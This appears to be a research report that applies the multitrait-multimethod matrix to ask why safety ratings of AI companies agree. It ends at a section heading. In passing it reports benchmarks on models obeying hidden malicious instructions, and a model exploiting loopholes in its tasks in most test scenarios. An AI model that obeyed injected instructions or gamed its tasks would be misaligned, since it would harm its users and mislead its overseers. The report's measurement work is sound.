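# Multitrait-multimethod analysis of agreement among safety ratings of AI companies

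## The ratings of AI companies and the question their agreement raises

A small group of companies develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Since 2023, nonprofits, university teams and testing firms have published ratings of how these companies handle safety and related matters, for readers including regulators, investors and campaigners. The raters assess quite different things, but their results overlap, mostly among the highest-rated companies.

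The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025 the expert panel for the *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third among seven companies. The three kept those places among eight companies in the December 2025 edition and among nine in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026. The grades are low, and even Anthropic got only a C+ each time.

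Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, used a different procedure and also ranked Anthropic first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave it 34 per cent, one point more than OpenAI. But the agreement among the ratings is only partial. The same paper placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, and placed G42, an Emirati company whose safety policy SaferAI had helped to write, above both. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI first, at 83 per cent.

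The ratings may agree because some AI companies have a better safety culture than others, and each rating picks up part of that difference. Or they may agree because the raters read the same documents and share the same impressions. The rankings alone cannot settle the matter. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a method for such questions, which compares several traits, each measured in several ways. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts their logic to 56 tests of AI models. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for the companies that make the models.

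### Who rates AI companies

Some ratings come from expert panels. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on each company, and a panel of outside academics and advocates (seven in 2026) uses it to assign letter grades in six domains. Other ratings come from document coders, who write a list of criteria and check what a company has published against it. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Wang and colleagues applied 30 yes-or-no indicators to companies that had signed voluntary commitments to the White House. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest in a series that began at Stanford University, scores how much companies disclose.

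Model tests assess the product. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the startup Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks that measure, among other things, how often a model obeys malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it processes. Incident records cover harms and breaches after release, and the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for them in 2026. The institute also sends every company a survey questionnaire, which five of the nine answered in 2026; other surveys could go to employees or outside researchers. None of these raters has the deep, secure access to non-public information that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes for third-party audits.

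### Safety culture and four qualities close to it

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that decide how people in an organisation treat safety when it conflicts with other goals. If an engineer finds a worrying test result two days before a launch, for example, the culture affects whether she reports it, whether her manager delays the launch, and whether colleagues think the delay is normal. A company that has never faced such a choice has given little evidence about its safety culture. Stelling and colleagues use the term "risk culture" for much the same thing, and divide it into the tone that leaders set, awareness of risk among staff, and the freedom to speak up.

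Four other qualities are easy to confuse with culture, partly because they leave more visible traces.

| Quality | What it is | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | How people treat safety when it conflicts with other goals | Staff testimony, decisions under pressure |
| Safety practice | What the company does to find and reduce risks | Tests it has run, safeguards in operation |
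| Written commitments | What the company promises to do | Safety frameworks, voluntary pledges |
| Transparency | How much the company lets outsiders see | Published policies, reports on models |
| Model safety | How the company's models behave | Benchmarks, attacks by testers, incidents |

A company can score high on one of these and low on another. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports such results. The opposite mismatch is harder to see from outside, because a company that has careful internal routines but publishes little would do badly in any study of documents. The SaferAI researchers admit that their method may underrate such a company. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies a zero for the security of model weights, the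 files that hold everything a model has learned, but they concede that security concerns may keep companies from describing what they do.

A company's policies may likewise not match its culture. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Index with a public whistleblowing policy, which counted in its favour. But according to the Institute, OpenAI published the policy only after press reports revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. That episode reflects rather badly on the company's culture, even though it led to the credit for transparency.

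Ratings of model safety sometimes differ from a company's other ratings. Alibaba Cloud has no published safety framework, and the 2026 panel failed it on risk assessment, but its models did better than expected on benchmarks. It received a C- for current harms, a domain that relies heavily on such tests, while Meta received a D-. Model safety may also not be a single trait. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result in Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions, where a series of up to 15 attacks compromised it only 2.3 per cent of the time. The company's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in its tasks in 62.8 per cent of another set of scenarios, though the comparison is loose because the models are different. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* makes a broader comparison and finds that benchmarks claiming to measure the same capability tend to rank models alike, whereas benchmarks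 with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often do not. The paper does not treat this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

Culture probably influences the other four qualities, but other things do too, including money, staff numbers and the law. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to any independent leadership on safety.

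### Correlation, reliability and validity

A correlation coefficient condenses the agreement between two sets of scores into one number between -1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the two sets rise together in a perfect straight line, -1 means that one falls as the other rises, and 0 means no such relation. The common version, Pearson's, takes the distances between scores seriously. That is a doubtful assumption when one rating averages letter grades and the other adds up percentages. Spearman's rank correlation avoids the problem by comparing only the order. It replaces each score by its rank, takes the difference d between a company's two ranks, and combines the differences for n companies, if there are no ties, as follows:

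ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Five companies appear in both the December 2025 edition of the Index and SaferAI's study, so their ratings can serve as a small worked example. Neither organisation published this comparison, and the calculations here and in the rest of this discussion of correlation are this report's own. Companies are ranked only among these five.

| Company | Index score | Index rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | d | d² |
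|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 16% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 21% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. (Pearson's coefficient for the same scores is 0.83.) Five companies are very few, so this apparently solid agreement could reflect small differences in scores or chance. Only 0.07 grade points separated xAI from Meta in the Index. If their order were reversed, the squared differences would add up to 2 and the coefficient would be 0.90. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 14 give a coefficient of at least 0.70, so two unrelated rankings would have about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing at least this well.

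A method is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated. The Index allows a rough check of this because the institute has run it several times. For the same five companies, the July and December 2025 rankings are identical, which gives a coefficient of 1.00. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta and xAI swapped places, which gives a coefficient of 0.90.

Both figures are high, but neither quite measures reliability. Companies change between editions, so a lower coefficient may reflect real change. The panel, however, hardly changed, and four of its members (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) graded in all three editions. The one swap, between Meta and xAI, may partly reflect cooperation with the rater, because answering the institute's questionnaire is itself an indicator. Meta did not answer it for the December edition but did for the next, while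 xAI did the reverse. The questionnaire is one indicator among 37, so it probably does not account for the whole swap.

A measure is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure, and one sign of this is that different methods of measuring that quality give similar results. A reliable measure need not be valid. For example, a panel that graded companies purely on reputation would rank them in much the same order every six months, because reputations change slowly. Its reliability coefficients from one edition to the next would be high, but they would contain no information about safety.

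The agreement of 0.70 between the Index and SaferAI is the more informative figure because it compares two methods, though how informative it is depends on how different those methods are.

### What could produce the agreement

Suppose that AI companies differ in one underlying safety culture. A company that usually settles internal arguments in favor of safety will tend to test more, make firmer promises, disclose more and release better-behaved models. Each rating would then measure the same difference in a different way, and a broad average of them would be a fair guide to it. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) provides some evidence for this, describing tests in which five companies ranked in much the same order on 14 characteristics of their models that have little obvious connection with one another. But one set of tests produced all 14 scores, so the tests themselves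 could also have caused the pattern.

Alternatively, the ratings may measure several distinct traits that go together for reasons other than culture. A large, rich company can afford an evaluation team, a policy staff and a long framework document. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked highest among their 16 companies, and most of the six are large. If so, the disagreements among ratings deserve as much attention as the agreement. Stelling and colleagues make roughly this argument about Meta and Google DeepMind, and they see the assessments as complementary. Their study scores explicit commitments, where Meta's framework is more specific, while other ratings also give credit for safety research and model cards.

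The least flattering explanation is that the ratings agree because they share sources, people or impressions. Some of this sharing is documented. For its grades on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers do the scoring. It takes other evidence from AI Lab Watch, a separate tracker that also scores companies. The two methods behind the 0.70 above are therefore not independent, at least for that part of the Index. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of the White House study's four authors, also worked on the 2025 transparency index, and the 2023 edition inspired the study's method.

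Reputation could also make ratings agree, even without a shared document. Psychologists speak of a halo effect when a rater's general impression raises or lowers every particular score. A reviewer who already thinks Anthropic is careful may read a vague passage in its framework more kindly than the same passage from xAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members of the 2026 panel share serious concerns about advanced AI. One of the Index's indicators gives credit to company leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a company whose leaders voice similar concerns has an advantage there. Whether that is bias depends on how much one values such statements. Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own.

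These explanations can all be partly true, in proportions that may differ from one rating to another.

None of the ratings set out to measure safety culture. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its Index's focus on observable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The Index does have an indicator for reporting culture, or whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns, but reviewers combine it with others into a single grade for governance and accountability, giving it whatever weight they think right. SaferAI's researchers score risk culture from the framework documents alone, so a company's score depends on what it has written about its own practices.

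## How the multitrait-multimethod matrix works and what each explanation predicts

The 0.70 coefficient between the Index and SaferAI's study is one entry in a much larger table that nobody has filled in. Psychologists in the 1950s often published single entries like this to show that a new test worked. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called them "uninterpretable in isolation from the total matrix" and explained how to build and read the whole table.

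Campbell and Fiske call any test or rating a trait-method unit, meaning a combination of the trait being measured and the procedure used to measure it. Scores differ partly because people differ in the trait and partly because they respond differently to the procedure. For example, pupils who write slowly lose marks in a written history exam regardless of how much history they know. Similarly, when a coder scores an AI company's risk assessment from its published framework, the score depends on both how the company assesses risk and how much its staff write down.

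A researcher who has only one trait or only one method cannot separate these influences. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike faced this problem in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. He thought that was unreasonably high and blamed the halo effect. He was probably right, but as Campbell and Fiske point out, he was relying on common sense, and someone could have replied that clever teachers learn to speak well. To settle the question, he would have needed another method, such as a written intelligence test. Using two methods to measure a single trait leaves a different problem, because the methods may share a distortion, and the 0.70 has that weakness.

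Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the question. Campbell and Fiske remark that one tester may want to study a response habit that another wants to remove. For example, a company's habit of publishing a great deal is the trait a transparency index measures, but it is method variance for anyone who scores risk assessment from published documents. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, find this boundary so ambiguous that they give traits and methods equal standing in their updated version of the matrix.

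### Reading a small matrix

Campbell and Fiske invented an example with three traits (A, B and C) and three methods. The table shows the part involving methods 1 and 2.

| | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | C, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 | C, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, method 1 | (0.89) | | | | | |
| B, method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | |
| C, method 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | |
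| A, method 2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | |
| B, method 2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | |
| C, method 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

For AI companies, traits A, B and C might be reporting culture, risk assessment and transparency, with an expert panel as method 1 and coding of documents as method 2. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the agreement of a measure with itself. The bold numbers form the validity diagonal, where different methods measure the same trait. The triangles next to the reliabilities (0.51, 0.38 and 0.37 for method 1, and 0.68, 0.59 and 0.58 for method 2) show correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The six small numbers around the validity diagonal are correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.

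Campbell and Fiske ask four things of such a table.

1. The validities should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify further study. This is the evidence for convergent validity, and 0.57, 0.57 and 0.46 provide it.
2. Each validity should exceed the values in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. For trait A that means 0.57 against 0.22, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.09.
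3. A measure should correlate more highly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. Trait A passes under method 1, since 0.57 exceeds 0.51 and 0.38, but fails under method 2, where the rival values are 0.68 and 0.59.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout. Here A and B have the highest correlation in every triangle.

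The last three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests frequently failed the second, though it seems almost too obvious to state, and they thought failure on the third was typical.

These rules guide careful reading but set no pass mark. In the textbook chapter *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim compares the task to a physician's reading of an X-ray and concedes that competent readers can reach different conclusions. Marsh and colleagues criticize the original guidelines for offering no formal tests and for mixing real relationships with measurement error. They propose a more exact version, but they demonstrate it on data from 18,047 people, so it is little help for a study of nine companies.

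It is not obvious where the 0.70 correlation belongs in this matrix. If the Index's overall score and SaferAI's framework score both measure safety culture, it belongs on the validity diagonal. If the Index measures general safety practice and SaferAI measures written commitments, it belongs with the pairs that share neither trait nor method, where a high value would be a warning sign.

### What real matrices look like

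One of the earliest matrices Campbell and Fiske found came from Kelley and Krey's 1934 work. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, nearly as high as the ratings' reliabilities (0.74 to 0.89). The validities, which are correlations between the two methods' measures of the same trait, were 0.13, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.16. Pairs of measures that shared neither trait nor method averaged 0.10 (own calculation from the published table), so sharing a trait raised the correlation between methods only slightly.

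The word-association test was partly responsible, because its reliabilities ran from only 0.28 to 0.42 and an unreliable measure cannot correlate highly with anything. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For school drive it gives 0.16 / √(0.89 × 0.36) = 0.28, the highest of the four corrected correlations (again own calculation), so unreliability explains some of the failure but not most of it. The children seem to have formed a general opinion of each classmate and based their ratings of all four traits on it.

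Mayo's 1956 study shows halo more clearly because it compared peer ratings with objective measures, a more trustworthy method. Among 166 people, the objective measures of intelligence and effort correlated only 0.10, while peer ratings of the same two qualities correlated 0.66. The ratings contained some information, with validities of 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. But rated intelligence also correlated 0.46 with measured effort, so the raters apparently gave hard workers credit for being clever.

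*Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) reports a better result. Three language models graded 40 transcripts for three skills of working with AI. Grades for the same skill from different models correlated 0.49 on average, against 0.08 for different skills from one model and 0.06 for different skills from different models. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske wanted, although the correlation across models for one skill was only 0.21. But all three models graded the same transcripts, so the result is little evidence of whether a transcript captures a person's skill.

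Convergence is usually easier to show than discriminant validity. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) describes 360 such tests on measures of six personality facets in simulated users. The validity was significantly above zero in 99 per cent of them, but it exceeded the same-method correlations in only 71 per cent, and in only 18 per cent for one facet, creative imagination. A published agreement between two ratings of AI companies corresponds to the first test, whether the validity is above zero.

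### The algebra behind the matrix

A simple model shows where these correlations come from. Suppose that every score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error:

score = trait part + method part + error

Variance measures how widely scores spread across companies. Let a be the share of variance due to the trait and b the share due to the method, with the remainder, 1 − a − b, due to error. Let r be the correlation between any two traits, and f the correlation between the method parts of any two methods, which measures how far their distortions run in the same direction. For simplicity, a and b are the same for every measure, and trait parts are uncorrelated with method parts.

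Two scores correlate as far as their parts do. If they measure the same trait by different methods, the trait part is common to both and contributes a, while the method parts contribute b times f. The same reasoning covers the other two cases:

- same trait, different methods: V = a + bf
- different traits, same method: S = ar + b
- neither in common: N = ar + bf

These equations simplify the standard ones. Conway, Lievens and colleagues (2004), in *Bias in the correlated uniqueness model for MTMM data*, write them with a separate loading for every measure. The squares of those loadings correspond to a and b here.

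If a = 0.3, b = 0.5, r = 0.5 and f = 0.8, the validity is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. The same-method correlation is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.65, and the correlation for pairs that share neither trait nor method is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. Someone who saw only the 0.70 would probably call it good agreement, but the trait supplies only 30 per cent of the variance, and more than half of the 0.70 (0.40) comes from the two methods making similar mistakes.

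The worked example is more severe than the typical case. Conway and colleagues collected estimates from reviews covering 147 published matrices. The average loadings were 0.55 for traits and 0.50 for methods, and the average correlations were 0.41 between traits and 0.28 between methods. Put into the equations (with a = 0.55² = 0.30 and b = 0.50² = 0.25), these averages give a validity of 0.37, a same-method correlation of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.19 between different traits measured by different methods. The trait share is 30 per cent, as in the worked example, but the validity is only about half as high because the method effects are weaker and less correlated.

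Ratings of AI companies may well resemble the severe example more than the average study, since their raters draw on the same small set of documents, but nobody has measured f for them. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) averages seven reviews of psychology and business research and attributes 41 per cent of the variance to traits, 24 per cent to methods and 33 per cent to error. The method share was between 18 and 32 per cent in every review. The paper also reports a dispute over how much this matters, with some scholars dismissing the problem as close to an urban legend. Method variance does not always inflate a correlation. If two methods distort ratings in unrelated ways (f = 0), the validity falls to a, which may understate how well a cleaner pair of measures would agree.

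### Why one culture and one reputation look alike

The three correlations do not determine the four unknowns. Subtracting the equations from one another gives two differences:

- V − N = a(1 − r)
- S − N = b(1 − f)

In the worked example these are 0.15 and 0.10. Every combination that keeps them at those values, with a and b adding up to 0.80, produces exactly the same matrix. Four of them are:

| Trait share (a) | Method share (b) | Correlation between traits (r) | Correlation between methods (f) | V | S | N |
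|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The trait share could be anywhere between 15 and 70 per cent, even if we rule out negative correlations between traits or between methods. The differences capture only the trait variance that the traits do not share and the method variance that the methods do not share. The shared variance of both kinds goes into N, where we cannot separate the two.

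Campbell and Fiske met this problem in data from a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist Philip Vernon had estimated that 61 per cent of the systematic variance came from a general factor, about 21 per cent from the form of the questions and about 11 per cent from the subject matter. The general factor could be real competence, perhaps from experience in workshops, or skill at multiple-choice tests, since both forms were multiple-choice. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the factor could not be interpreted without more varied methods and more independent traits.

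The requirement that a validity exceed the same-method correlations is also less demanding than it looks. The equations show that V is larger than S whenever a(1 − r) is larger than b(1 − f), a comparison that excludes whatever the methods share. The worked example passes even though its method share is larger than its trait share. But a measure with a trait share of 0.60 and a method share of 0.20 fails if the traits correlate at 0.90 and the methods are unrelated. *A primer on method effects on observed correlations with examples* (2024) uses the same kind of model to work towards a possible reinterpretation of the 1959 criteria.

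For AI companies, the explanations are hardest to tell apart at the extremes. If a single safety culture determines every trait (r = 1) and the ratings contain no method variance, then with a = 0.6, V, S and N are all 0.60. If instead the ratings contain no trait variance and each repeats the same reputation (f = 1), then with b = 0.6, V, S and N are again all 0.60, so the two matrices are identical. Wealth gives the same result if it raises every trait, since r is then close to 1 even without a shared culture.

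Somewhat less extreme cases do produce different matrices, but the difference hardly helps to tell the two accounts apart. A culture account with a = 0.55, b = 0.10, r = 0.95 and f = 0.20 gives V = 0.57, S = 0.62 and N = 0.54. A reputation account with a = 0.10, b = 0.55, r = 0.20 and f = 0.95 gives V = 0.62, S = 0.57 and N = 0.54. V and S swap values, and only the reputation matrix satisfies Campbell and Fiske. The gap of 0.05 is also far too small to detect with the available companies, since the order of xAI and Meta alone can move the 0.70 by four times as much.

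Better software would not remove the ambiguity, because the standard statistical model has no unique solution when all loadings are equal or when two traits cannot be told apart, and real data usually come close to one of these cases (Kenny 2012, *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*). Kenny also describes an alternative model that estimates how similar the methods are, and it may show that methods with different names are the same method.

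### Should a good culture raise every trait?

A defender of the ratings could object that a good safety culture should improve reporting, risk assessment and transparency together, so high correlations between them are expected and aren't evidence against the ratings.

Much of the objection is right. Campbell and Fiske expected related traits to correlate, both within a method and across methods, and their criteria compare correlations without requiring any to be near zero. A high r is therefore not a fault in a measure. But if culture raises every trait, it should do so whichever method is used. A company with a good culture would then score well on risk assessment in an expert panel and well on transparency in a coding of documents, and N would be about as high as S. The objection can therefore justify a high N but not a gap between S and N, because that gap equals b(1 − f) and comes only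 from the methods. Good character does not explain why Kelley and Krey's peer ratings correlated at 0.63 or more within the method but at about 0.10 with the other test's measures of different traits.

The objection also has a drawback. If validities are no higher than N, a panel's grades in six domains carry no separate information about each domain, so a company could not learn from them that its risk assessment lags behind its governance. Campbell and Fiske's standard example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.40 with subtests of general mental ability that used different kinds of task. The test may have measured something, but these correlations gave no reason to call it social intelligence.

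A trait that raises every other quality is also hard to define. Anyone who proposes safety culture as an explanation should be able to name some qualities it doesn't affect, which can then serve as a check on the explanation.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Three additions to the matrix would help distinguish the explanations. The first is a marker trait, a quality that safety culture should not predict, scored by the same raters in the same way. The second is a method that uses no public documents, and the third is a set of companies whose reputations don't match their practices. The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the agreement.

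| Evidence | One safety culture | Distinct traits | Shared documents | Shared reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods (V) | High | High | High where both methods use the documents | High |
| Different traits, same method (S) | High | Lower than V, unless company size raises all traits | High | High |
| Neither in common (N) | Nearly as high as V | Lowest, with the same exception | High among document-based methods | Nearly as high as V |
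| Marker trait against safety scores | Near zero | Near zero | Positive if the marker also comes from company documents | Positive |
| Method without public documents | Agrees with the others | Agrees on the same trait only | Disagrees | Agrees if its raters know the reputations |
| Good reputation, poor practice | Low scores | Low only on the traits where practice is poor | Scores follow the documents | High scores |

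The marker trait helps most in solving the equations. If it has no true correlation with the safety traits, r is zero for those pairs, so marker and safety scores correlate at b within a method and at bf across methods. Two rows of the earlier table, with trait shares of 0.30 and 0.60, produced identical matrices. Adding a marker distinguishes them, because the first row implies marker correlations of 0.50 within a method and 0.40 across methods, while the second implies 0.20 and 0.10. Subtracting the cross-method marker correlation from the validity gives the trait share, which is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 in the first case and 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 in the second.

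Thorndike's ratings of voice quality served this purpose unintentionally. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), which develops a questionnaire about leadership in organisations, uses respondents' colour preference for the same purpose. The study recalculated the correlations between leadership and related constructs after removing the variance they shared with colour preference, then compared the results with the original correlations.

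No equally harmless marker is available for companies. Panel members could grade the design of each company's consumer apps, and document coders could score the clarity of its pricing pages. But a careful company may be careful about these too, and a rich one can pay for good designers, so a positive correlation would not be pure halo. If the true correlation is above zero, the marker overstates method variance. A trivial marker such as the company's logo avoids that problem, but reviewers may not feel any halo about logos, and the marker would then understate method variance. Leonard and Simmering (2024), in *A metacognitive approach to understanding what marker variables measure*, tested commonly used markers and found that they drew similar reactions from respondents and created little psychological separation between the questions of interest. They also found method variance without serious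 bias, which gives some support to the sceptics, although their data came from questionnaires and not from panels judging companies. Using several markers of different kinds would be sensible.

Company size is better treated as a possible cause of the correlations between traits than as a marker of a company's culture. If those correlations largely disappear among companies of similar size, money explains them better than culture does.

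The argument for adding a method that doesn't use public documents is that it lowers f. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* says that every method has flaws, but that ideally the methods are "differently flawed". If a new method's distortions correlate with the old ones at 0.1 instead of 0.8, validity in the worked example drops from 0.70 to 0.35. In the alternative with a trait share of 0.60, validity also starts at 0.70 but only falls to 0.62. Agreement that stays high after such a change is therefore good evidence for a real trait.

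Campbell and Fiske's best data show how much shared information can matter. Trainee clinical psychologists, 124 in all, were rated on 22 traits by themselves, by teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by staff who had already seen the other two sets of ratings. Staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.43 on average, but teammate ratings and self-ratings at only 0.21 (own calculation from the published validities). Other differences contributed to this gap: staff and teammates both judged from outside, each of their scores combined three people's judgments, and the trainees rated themselves within a narrow, favourable range. Campbell and Fiske doubted that seeing the earlier ratings had influenced the staff much, but they still treated the teammates and trainees as the most clearly independent pair and gave that comparison the most weight.

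The Future of Life Institute's reviewers are in a similar position to the staff, at least for safety frameworks, since they work with SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Incident records, tests of models or a confidential survey of employees would be more independent. A survey of outside researchers might not be more independent, because people who have never read a company's framework still know its reputation.

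Using model tests for this purpose has a problem. Campbell and Fiske warn that if a study measures traits A and B with a questionnaire and trait C by observing behaviour, A and B will tend to correlate with each other and not with C simply because of the methods. Present ratings have much the same structure, since they score commitments and transparency from documents and model safety from tests. If the test results disagree with the other ratings, model safety may be a different trait, or the shared use of documents may have inflated the agreement between the others. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the same trait in both ways, and a benchmark for a trait like reporting culture is hard to imagine.

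When a new method's results differ from those of existing methods, the reason is unclear. Campbell and Fiske write that both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The word-association test failed to match the peer ratings partly because of unreliability, and an employee survey with few respondents could fail to match the expert panels for the same reason. Agreement between independent methods would therefore be more informative than disagreement.

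The model assumes that the trait and method parts of a rating are uncorrelated, which is doubtful for AI companies because their reputations are partly earned. If reviewers think well of a company because its staff have behaved well for years, the halo in their grades carries real information about its culture, and calling it method variance is unfair to them. If reputation and practice put every company in the same order, correlations cannot separate the two, however many raters take part, which is why companies whose reputation and practice diverge matter.

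Such companies are easiest to find when new information comes out. Outsiders could not have taken OpenAI's restrictive non-disparagement clauses into account before the press reported them, so on that point at least, the company's reputation may have been better than its practice. A rater who graded the company both before and after the reports could check which grades fell. If only the whistleblowing grade fell, that would suggest careful grading. If grades for unrelated matters also fell, halo would be a natural explanation, though a reviewer might reply that the clauses were evidence about the whole culture. A drop in the grade for a marker trait would be harder to justify that way.

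A company with strong practice and a weak reputation would be just as useful, but harder to identify from outside. G42 is a possible example because its framework scored highly, but SaferAI helped write that framework, which makes the score weaker evidence.

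## Expert panel grades: the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* gives each company six domain grades and an overall score, so it can supply the matrix's correlations between different traits measured by one method. The main data here come from the fourth edition (summer 2026), the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page. The institute publishes grades but no correlations, so all coefficients in this section were calculated for this report.

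### From evidence to grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Share of the overall score per indicator, if weights are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 1.9% |
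| Safety frameworks | 4 | Identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks, technical safety research | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy, reporting culture | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, voluntary pledges, lobbying | 1.7% |

The staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. They arranged it in grading sheets, tables comparing the nine companies on each indicator, and sent these to the seven reviewers. The sheets also summarised Chinese AI rules, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises, which a reviewer used to American practice might misread.

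Reviewers graded the domains closest to their expertise. Each letter has a fixed meaning that does not depend on how other companies do. In risk assessment, for example, a B stands for robust assessments with limited external review, and an F for no credible assessment. But reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score.

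This gives an indicator more influence if it is grouped with few others. Reporting culture, the indicator closest to safety culture, would make up about 4 per cent of the overall score if the governance reviewers weighted their four indicators equally. Nobody outside the panel knows what weights they actually used.

The table shows the published grades, with the value of each letter on the American scale that the institute uses.

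| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.3) | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | D+ (1.3) | B (3.0) | B+ (3.3) | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) | C (2.0) | B- (2.7) | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | C- (1.7) | B- (2.7) | 2.01 |
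| Meta | D+ (1.3) | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F (0) | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.0) | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0) | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- (0.7) | F (0) | D (1.0) | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.0) | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | 0.33 |

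The letter grades are coarser than the scores behind them. For every company, the average of the six letter values is lower than the published overall score, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai), so the institute seems to round down. OpenAI's score has dropped by only 0.03 points since the previous edition, but its grade fell from C+ to C. An F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7, which hides any differences among the six companies that failed existential safety.

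### Fifteen correlations from one panel

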